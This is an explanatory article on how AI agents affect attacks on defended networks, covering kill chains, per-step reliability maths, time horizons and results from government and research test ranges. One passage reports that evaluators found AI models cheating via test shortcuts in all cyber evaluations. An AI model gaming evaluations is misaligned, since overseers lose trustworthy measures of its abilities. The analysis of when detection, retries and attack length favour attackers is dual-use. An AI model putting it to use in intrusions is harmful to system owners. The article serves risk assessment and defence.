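# How AI agents change attacks on defended computer systems

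## What does an attack on a defended computer system involve?

A cyberattack is an attempt to do something with a computer system that the people in charge of it have not allowed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted the possible harms into three kinds: someone reads information without permission, alters it without permission, or keeps the rightful users from it. A ransomware gang does all three when it copies a company's files, encrypts the originals and demands money.

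For decades, people carried out the difficult parts of attacks on defended computer systems by hand. AI agents can now do much of that work. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it takes an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. How much agents change these attacks depends on which steps an attack requires and on the obstacles to each step.

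### An intrusion in outline

In this invented example, a criminal group wants to get the customer records of a dental supplies wholesaler with four hundred staff and hold them to ransom.

The group starts outside the company's network, reading what the company has published about itself and checking which of its machines respond to connections from the internet. One of them, a server that lets staff work from home, has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. Some authorities use the word more broadly. Most definitions of *vulnerability* in the glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, also cover weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and controls. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also includes user error and features that work as intended but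 that an attacker can misuse.

To use a vulnerability, the group needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. How hard an exploit is to obtain depends a good deal on who else knows about the flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know, the flaw is a zero-day. Once it is public, it becomes an n-day, according to TechTarget's definition of *zero-day vulnerability*. By then a fix usually exists, but it protects only those who install it. The wholesaler has not yet installed it, so an exploit for an n-day is enough for the group.

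Definitions of "zero-day" differ slightly. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, which can include flaws the maker knew about but had not yet fixed. It counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures cover only detected cases, but they are small beside the number of flaws that become public, which NCSC put at nearly 8,000 in a single year a decade ago. NCSC also reported that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds and that attackers usually tried off-the-shelf tools first. Few criminals would therefore have used one against a dental wholesaler.

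The exploit gives the group control of one server. A restart or a routine update could end this foothold, so the group first makes sure that it can get back in. It then discovers that the account it controls has few permissions, so it looks for a second weakness, finds one, and uses it to gain an administrator's rights. With those rights, it moves from machine to machine until it reaches the customer database. It copies out the records and sends its demand.

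An attack chain is the whole sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour called ATT&CK. It lists fifteen tactics, which are goals such as getting into the network, maintaining a foothold, gaining higher-level permissions, moving through the environment and stealing data. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intruder who gains higher-level permissions and moves to another machine may have to repeat the whole process there. NCSC likewise describes persistent attackers who repeat the stages, probing each time for a weakness that takes them closer to their goal.

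### What "defended" means

The wholesaler's network was barely defended. A defended system has layered protections, owners who keep it updated, and people or tools that watch it and can respond. An organisation can have one of these without the others.

Updating is the most familiar defense. Had the wholesaler installed the fix, the group would have needed another way in. Careful design can keep some flaws from arising, but nobody prevents them all. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight design principles, drawn from experience, that tend to reduce "both the number and the seriousness" of them. According to Richard Smith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had drawn up a first list of five the year before, based on his work on Multics, an early multi-user system.

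Layers of defence limit the damage an attacker can do after getting in. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the rights that the job requires. The wholesaler could have set up its home-working server to connect staff to their own desktops and reach nothing else. The group would still have taken over the server through the same flaw, but it would have needed further steps to reach the customer records. Separation of privilege, another of the eight principles, works like a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys held by different people, so one theft or one deceived employee is not enough to open it.

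Another protection is monitoring, so that someone notices a break-in. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this under the name of compromise recording, and had doubts about it. They compared it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner finds out. But they objected that a computer break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and that a clever attacker can undo any other traces, including stored records of tampering. The objection still holds. In its April 2026 revision of the catalogue, MITRE split the goal of evading defences into two, hiding from the people who monitor a system and breaking the tools they use to do it. Organisations still rely on monitoring because it is the only one of these protections that works against an intruder who has already got past the others. Someone at the wholesaler who saw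 the home-working server copying the customer database at night could have disconnected it.

The word "hardened" can refer to any of this, which causes a lot of confusion. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), use it in two senses: once alongside patching, for reducing the vulnerabilities that are easiest to reach, and once for audit logging, which removes no vulnerabilities and only helps people notice attacks. Charrier and colleagues suggest that "browser hardening" is working, because browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. They mean protections built into the product, which in a browser include containment measures that keep a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that an agent did or did not break into a "hardened" system unless its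 author explains which kind of hardening the system had.

### The work factor and the kill chain

An older idea, the work factor, helps in judging how much a protection is worth. Computing took it from analysts of physical security. As Saltzer and Schroeder describe it, the work factor compares the effort needed to get past a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, would need about 53 days nonstop to try them all, so four letters might be adequate against that person. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would finish in under half a second. The strength of a password therefore depends on the attacker's resources as well as on the password itself.

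Saltzer and Schroeder added in 1975 that comparing an attacker's resources with the work an attack requires applies "only imperfectly" to computers. An attacker can try every password, but many protections leave nothing to try, because no sequence of permitted requests lets an outsider in. The attacker must then wait for the hardware to fail by accident or search for a mistake in how the system was built, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. Searching for mistakes is skilled work, and people now give it to agents. Agents therefore affect both sides of the comparison, because they add to the attacker's resources and change how long it takes to find a mistake.

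Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin later developed the intrusion kill chain at Lockheed Martin, the US arms manufacturer, in response to patient, well-funded spies who kept getting past antivirus software and patching. They borrowed the phrase from US military doctrine, where a kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the strike. Their version divides an intrusion into seven steps: studying the target, preparing the means of attack, delivering it, exploiting a vulnerability, installing software that maintains access, setting up control from outside, and acting on the goal. The intruder has to complete all seven, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

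A single flaw may take an intruder through one link of the kill chain, with the goal still several links away. The common complaint that defenders must be right everywhere while an attacker needs only one flaw is about getting in, not reaching that goal. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such intruders "have no inherent advantage over defenders". They also argued that attackers re-use their tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions affordable, so defenders can learn from each failed attempt what to look for in the next.

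The argument depends on some conditions. Breaking a link ends only one attempt, and the spies made many, so an attacker's chances depend on both the number of links and the number of tries. Breaking a link also works only if the attacker has no way around it. If three routes lead to the database, blocking one leaves the other two open. Finally, attackers repeated themselves partly to save human effort. If an agent can easily prepare something new for each attempt, defenders may learn less from the last one.

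The seven links also cover the early stages of an attack in more detail than the later ones. The dental wholesaler's intruders had completed six of them by the time they controlled their first server, and everything they did after that (gaining rights, moving between machines, taking the records) falls inside the seventh. A large part of the work takes place inside the network, and MITRE's list divides that part much more finely.

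### Why there were so few serious attacks

Worms and viruses have long spread without human attention, and Hutchins and colleagues credited antivirus software with greatly reducing that risk. They worried about intrusions in which a person at the keyboard looked at what the network contained and decided what to do next. Few people can do this well, and that scarcity protected most potential victims.

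Herley's (2010) *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares the economics of scalable and targeted attacks. A scalable attack, such as a fraudulent email to millions of addresses, costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes effort for every victim. The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and must therefore choose victims who are worth much more than average. This works only if that value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside.

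Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce the criminal's calculation to one line:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

Carlini and colleagues compare a program with 10 million users to one with 10,000. An exploit for the smaller program is probably much cheaper, but not a thousand times cheaper. As a hypothetical example, suppose each victim yields one dollar, and an exploit costs $1 million for the popular program and $50,000 for the obscure one. The first attack makes a profit of $9 million, while the second loses $40,000. So criminals attacked popular software. They also treated all their victims alike, because a person would have had to spend time finding out what each victim would pay most to protect. According to Carlini and colleagues, attackers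 could tailor an attack to a few victims or attack many people in the same way, but they could almost never do both.

This limit mattered less to states, which already had the people and the money. It held back criminals, and it protected organisations like the dental wholesaler, because few skilled groups would have devoted weeks of an expert's time to a target too small to justify it.

### What an agent adds

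A language model by itself takes in and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and writes a program around it. The program carries out each action the model specifies, returns the result to the model as text, and collects the next action. This loop repeats until the model reaches its goal, ends the attempt or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. The token budget sets most of the attempt's computing cost.

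A conventional scanning tool works through a fixed list of checks and prints the results, whereas an AI agent can respond to an unfamiliar error message by trying something else, which used to require a person. Someone still has to start the attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported autonomous multi-stage attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), and specified that its testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it access to the network.

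Testers measure such abilities on targets built for the purpose. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is easy because the contestant either has the flag or does not. But even the expert-level challenges "only test specific skills in isolation", according to AISI, while a real attack involves dozens of linked steps across many machines. An agent might solve every challenge in a collection and still fail to attack a company network, where nothing indicates which flaw matters and an early mistake can ruin later steps.

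A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or measuring attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes a safe and legal environment that may combine real equipment with virtual machines and can imitate the internet's traffic, web pages and email. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would take about 20 hours to complete them all. Because the steps come in order, testers can record how far an agent got as well as whether it finished.

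However, a range has only the defenses its builders include. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and none of the defensive tools that companies often run, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. An agent can finish such a range even if its behavior might have got it removed from a monitored network at the first machine.

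## Why does the number of steps in an attack matter?

Take an attack with 32 steps, as many as AISI's simulated corporate network has, and suppose that the attacker must complete every one. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one makes the next neither easier nor harder. The attacker's chance of reaching the goal is then the product of the chances for the separate steps:

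chance of completing the attack = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₃₂

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%.

| Chance of success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | Length at which the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 0.1% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 4% | 14 steps |
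| 99% | 90% | 72% | 53% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). An agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps with an overall chance of success s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete an attack ten times as long with the same overall chance of success.

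Small differences in per-step reliability may explain the gaps between models on long tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If each step is equally likely to succeed and the chance of finishing is the product of the per-step chances, those results correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but over 32 steps, a difference of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the number of completed attacks.

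### Retries, and the steps they do not help

In the product model, an attack ends at the first failure, but an agent can try again. Suppose it gets one retry at each step, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. A step that succeeds 95% of the time on each try then fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With each step now succeeding 99.75% of the time, the chain of 32 succeeds about 92% of the time instead of 19%. If the defender adds ten more steps of the same kind, the attack still succeeds about 90% of the time.

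Now suppose that one of the 32 steps succeeds only 10% of the time and that retrying it doesn't help. The step might require a usable flaw that only one system in ten has. The attack's chance of success then falls from 92% to about 9%. This one step protects the system far more than ten steps that an agent can repeat until they work.

Agents have become better at trying something different after an action fails. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Twelve of GPT-4's runs failed because it repeated an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of o1's. The number of runs that failed because the agent gave up too early rose from 8 for GPT-4 to 16 for o1, although o1's failures came on harder tasks.

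Still, retries help less than calculated if the agent fails for the same reason each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, about the limit of the model's ability. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help only with the mixed third. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

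Two steps with the same average success rate can differ in how much a retry helps. If a step succeeds 95% of the time because the agent makes a random slip in one try out of twenty, a retry will nearly always work, but if the failures occur because one network in twenty is set up in a way the agent cannot handle, retrying on that network won't help.

### Detection

So far we have assumed that nobody is watching the network. Suppose instead that the defender has a 2% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. An attacker would then get through 32 steps unnoticed 52% of the time and 64 steps 27% of the time. With this monitoring, extra steps help the defender even if the agent finds every one of them easy.

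The 2% figure is only an illustration, and the risk can vary from step to step. One step with a 48% chance of exposure carries the same total risk for the attacker as 32 steps with a 2% chance each.

Detection also makes retries dangerous. If every try carries the 2% risk, the chance of success for the attacker with one retry per step falls from 92% to about 47%. The effect is larger on hard steps. If a step works by luck once in a hundred tries, an agent that makes 300 tries on an unwatched network has a 95% chance of getting past it. With a 2% chance of exposure at each try, the defender catches the agent first about two times out of three, even if the agent can keep trying indefinitely.

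A longer attack chain helps a defender if it includes a step that an attacker cannot get through by retrying, or if each added step gives someone another chance to notice the intruder. If nobody is monitoring the network, adding easy steps mostly just raises the attacker's computing costs.

### Time horizons

Success rates for individual steps are hard to find. Researchers more often have success rates for whole tasks of different lengths, which they summarise as a time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

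Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on the majority. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve falls to 80%. AISI uses the 80% horizon for cyber tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's test suite and the token budget was 2.5 million.

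A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. According to METR, agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of a model could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a step that consists of searching through a lot of material may take a human attacker weeks without being "long" for a group of agents.

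Measured horizons have grown quickly, by about sixfold in nine months according to METR (2026), but they are imprecise. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Models have since kept improving and become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

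### Do agents have a half-life?

If a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, an agent's chance of success should fall as the task gets longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

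The proposal also predicts that an agent's horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

On METR's tasks, Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted the success rates about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant rate predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, so the ratios were consistently below the prediction.

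People did not fit the pattern either. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant failure rate would put their success at twelve hours at about 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or that the curve might only reflect averaging over people of different ability.

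Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted value of k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

The change matters a good deal for both long and short tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 25% chance of completing a twenty-hour task at a constant rate, but a 35% chance with a k of 0.6. At a constant rate, it would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes, compared with about half a minute with a k of 0.6. METR's own curve gives different 99% horizons again, and Ord concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain". An attacker who can try again elsewhere has more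 use for an agent that only sometimes succeeds at long tasks than most honest users do.

However, a falling curve of this shape can arise even if an agent gets no safer as it proceeds. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half hard, with a 10% chance. Each task's failure rate would be constant, and the average success rate would be 50% at one hour. At two hours it would be 41%, instead of the 25% expected if all tasks were equally hard, because nearly all the tasks that agents still complete at that length are easy. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved more generally that the curves researchers fit to time-horizon data can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

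Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ from one another. Zhao's estimates from METR's repeated runs lean towards a rising failure rate for several of the strongest models. This depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short task, and Zhao found a case where that is false. In an experiment, Zhao asked an open model, Qwen3-8B, to work through a chain of small sums with either 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The model got them right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, largely because the long version required looking up numbers in longer lists. When Zhao set the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of the short version.

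Doing sums is very different from attacking a network, where an agent can often tell immediately whether a step has worked. But the experiment shows that even one model doing one kind of step may not have a single success rate.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. The failure rate per minute of human time therefore can't be constant across both ranges.

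AISI reports that its separate cyber tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, are too short to determine how sharply the newest models' reliability falls as tasks get longer. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether the agent will complete an attack several times longer.

### Shared causes, other routes and skipped steps

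The product model's weakest assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose again that each of 32 steps succeeds 95% of the time. If all the failures have one cause, such as a kind of network that the agent cannot make sense of, they occur in the same 5% of attacks and the other 95% succeed. If the failures are spread out as much as possible, every attack can contain at least one, and none succeeds. Independence gives a success rate of 19%, but the same per-step rate is compatible with anything from 0% to 95%.

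Real networks are probably easier to attack than the number of steps suggests in some ways, and harder in others. If an organisation sets up all its machines the same way, an attacker who gets past one protection can also get past its copies, so ten identical protections may be worth little more than one. But if the attacker misunderstands something early on, all the later steps can fail.

Sinha and colleagues found an effect of this second sort in a simple test. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first total right, but by turn 15 even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had completed fewer than half of their runs without a mistake. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the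 more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not have this problem, which suggests that it will matter less for current agents than it did for earlier ones.

Shared causes also affect repeated attacks. An attacker with a 19% chance of getting into each of ten networks has an 88% chance of getting into at least one if the outcomes are independent. But if all ten run the same well-designed product and the agent cannot get past it, trying the other nine does not improve the attacker's chances.

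Not every attack needs every step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 risk model, also assumes that an attacker must succeed at every step of an attack, but it first selects only the MITRE tactics relevant to a given scenario. The number of steps is therefore a property of the particular attack, not of the network. If an attacker starts with access that makes ten of the 32 steps unnecessary, the chance of completing the attack at 95% success per step rises from 19% to 32%.

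Alternative routes further weaken the case for counting steps. Suppose an attacker has three separate ways into the part of the network they want to reach, and each works 40% of the time. An attacker who can try all three gets in 78% of the time. Closing one route completely lowers that to 64%, and adding a dozen steps to it can't lower it further. But if all three routes later pass through a single point that only 10% of attackers can get past by any means, the chance of success is at most 10%.

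## How far do agents get in test networks that nobody defends?

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. After joint tests, CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, reported that four publicly released models had completed the network by the summer. The two most capable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

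The range has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network, so unlike the dental wholesaler's intruders, it doesn't have to break in from the internet. The builders included a route from there to full takeover. The agent has to find and follow it without help, but no defender interferes.

Some of the scores changed between reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first counted 2 finishes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, but it later reported 3 in 10. Mythos Preview's count rose from 3 to 6 when AISI tested a newer version of the model. That increase could be luck, since if both versions finished 45% of the time, the count would rise by three or more between two sets of ten attempts about one time in eight. But the newer version also finished a range that the older one could not.

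That range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The older version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

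Cooling Tower was therefore harder than the corporate network, even though it has only seven steps rather than 32. Under the product model from the previous section, the newer version succeeded at about 84% of steps in Cooling Tower, compared with 98.4% in the corporate network. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, partly because the builders of a range decide what counts as one step.

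### Getting most of the way

An agent that completes most of an attack on average may still rarely finish it. The product model also gives a rough estimate of how often an agent should finish. If every step is equally likely to succeed, an agent that averages 16 of 32 steps succeeds at about 95% of the steps it tries and should complete the whole attack in about 22% of its attempts.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Expected share of attempts finished | Attempts actually finished |
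|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to draw firm conclusions from any one row, but all the models finished less often than expected. One possible reason is that a few steps are much harder than the others and repeatedly stop the same agent. Another is that agents run out of tokens before they finish.

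In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the progress curves why models stall. A model might lack the skill for a particular step, or it might lose control of a long plan.

### Token budgets and shortcuts

AISI limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. An attempt that ends at the limit is therefore weak evidence of what the same agent could do with twice as many.

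A fixed budget also complicates comparisons over time. AISI found that recent models gain more from larger budgets than older models do, so a low limit hides more of a new model's ability. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI reported that raising the limit changes both the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the strongest models appear to improve. An attacker is not bound by the budget that testers set to make results comparable, and can continue for as long as the target is worth the expense.

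A limited budget can make an agent's score too low, but an agent can also reach the goal by a shortcut that exists only in the test, and then its score overstates what it could do in a real network. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can check for shortcuts by reading the record of what the agent did, but a count of finished attempts does not separate shortcuts from real successes.

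### How fast the time horizon has grown

AISI also has a larger collection of separate tasks, such as attacking a web application or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI classes tasks as expert-level if they typically require ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

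AISI uses these tasks to estimate time horizons because two ranges are too few. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the strongest models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, counting tasks completed with 80% reliability. Over a year, the time horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one.

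AISI fits its trend to a small number of models, so a few strong releases can change the slope considerably. The revision therefore does not mean that progress suddenly became almost twice as fast that winter. But the February estimate does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well short of 8.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because it had too few difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

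That limit was 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of what AISI allowed on the ranges. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published horizons therefore estimate what models can do within this limit, and AISI says they understate what the models can do with more tokens and better software around them.

The human completion times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which most affect the estimates for the newest models.

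METR's separate measurements of software tasks show similar growth. In the spring of 2026, AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This similarity makes it less likely that the rapid growth comes from something peculiar to AISI's tasks. But both collections consist of tasks with a clear goal and a reliable way to check success, so it remains unclear how either trend applies to an attack on a company.

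### Larger networks with more to search

"The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and many of them matter to the attack. In a real network, most machines are no use to an intruder. To reflect this, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, built eight simulated company networks. Of the 156 machines in these networks, 113 play no part in the intended attacks. Some of the networks also have defences, including simulated defenders.

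Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. In the hardest version, the agent received only the address of its entry point and had 500 steps and two hours to take over as much of the network as it could. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded at 31.7% of the tasks on average, while the other five combinations averaged between 6% and 15%.

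The average hides large differences between networks. The best agents took over some networks almost completely but got no further than the entry point in others. Liu and colleagues found that agents failed mainly because they spent many of their steps on machines with no usable weakness and neglected to search the machines they had already captured. In one network, agents broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically, as an experienced intruder would, for passwords and other information that would have taken them further.

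When the researchers told the agents how the network was laid out and which weaknesses to use, GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3%. It still failed at more than half of the tasks, so searching for this information was only part of the difficulty. The two-hour limit may have caused some of the remaining failures.

A separate set of tests covered 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. An attacker might use vulnerabilities like these to get into a network. Eighteen were zero-days, 56 were publicly known and the researchers had planted the other 36. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of them on average. It did worse on vulnerabilities deeper in the application, detecting 35% of those two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. Telling agents which pages to examine raised success rates by as much as 22 percentage points.

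Repeated attempts helped, but less than they would have if every task had been equally difficult and every attempt independent. With three attempts per task, GPT-5.5 solved 43.9% of the network tasks and 28.2% of the web tasks at least once, compared with the roughly 68% and 41% expected under those assumptions. METR's repeated runs had the same pattern.

These results make it hard to tell how much protection a large network offers by itself, because the eight networks differ in many ways. *RangeFactory* (2026) isolates the effect of size. Its collection, RangeBench, places each of 287 attack chains in four network settings, making 1,148 ranges. Four agents made one attempt at each range, with up to 300 turns and one hour. A larger surrounding network only moderately affected whether they succeeded, but they spent much more effort exploring machines unrelated to the attack.

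However, the agents in that comparison knew the layout of the network, the services to attack and the credentials they would need. An agent without this information would probably lose more time in a large network. Even then, the network's size would mainly use up the agent's budget, so it protects best against an attacker with a small budget. OpenAI and others have also released better models since these tests. Liu and colleagues found that their agents' main weakness was deciding where to look, and agents could get better at this without learning anything new about hacking.

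### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits flaws with varying protections in place.

On this index, the version of Mythos Preview released to selected organisations in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributed claims that the two models were about equally capable partly to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score.

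The evidence for a real jump in exploitation is strong, but Epoch AI's index is not an independent confirmation of what AISI found. The index includes AISI's ranges, which were one of the four sources that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. The other three were tests of exploits against browser code, other widely used software and digital contracts, so the jump does not depend on AISI's ranges alone.

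It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software. If people search much harder, they'll find more flaws even with a tool that is no better than the last one.

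Epoch AI's best evidence that earlier models were already good comes from curl, a program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true of curl, but curl is a single program that people have examined unusually closely. A test on neglected software might come out differently.

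The two abilities also help each other. Because Mythos Preview is good at building exploits, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real, and companies that used it reported fewer false positives. A list of a thousand possible flaws is of little use if most are false and each takes an hour to check. A shorter, more accurate list saves defenders and attackers much of that work.

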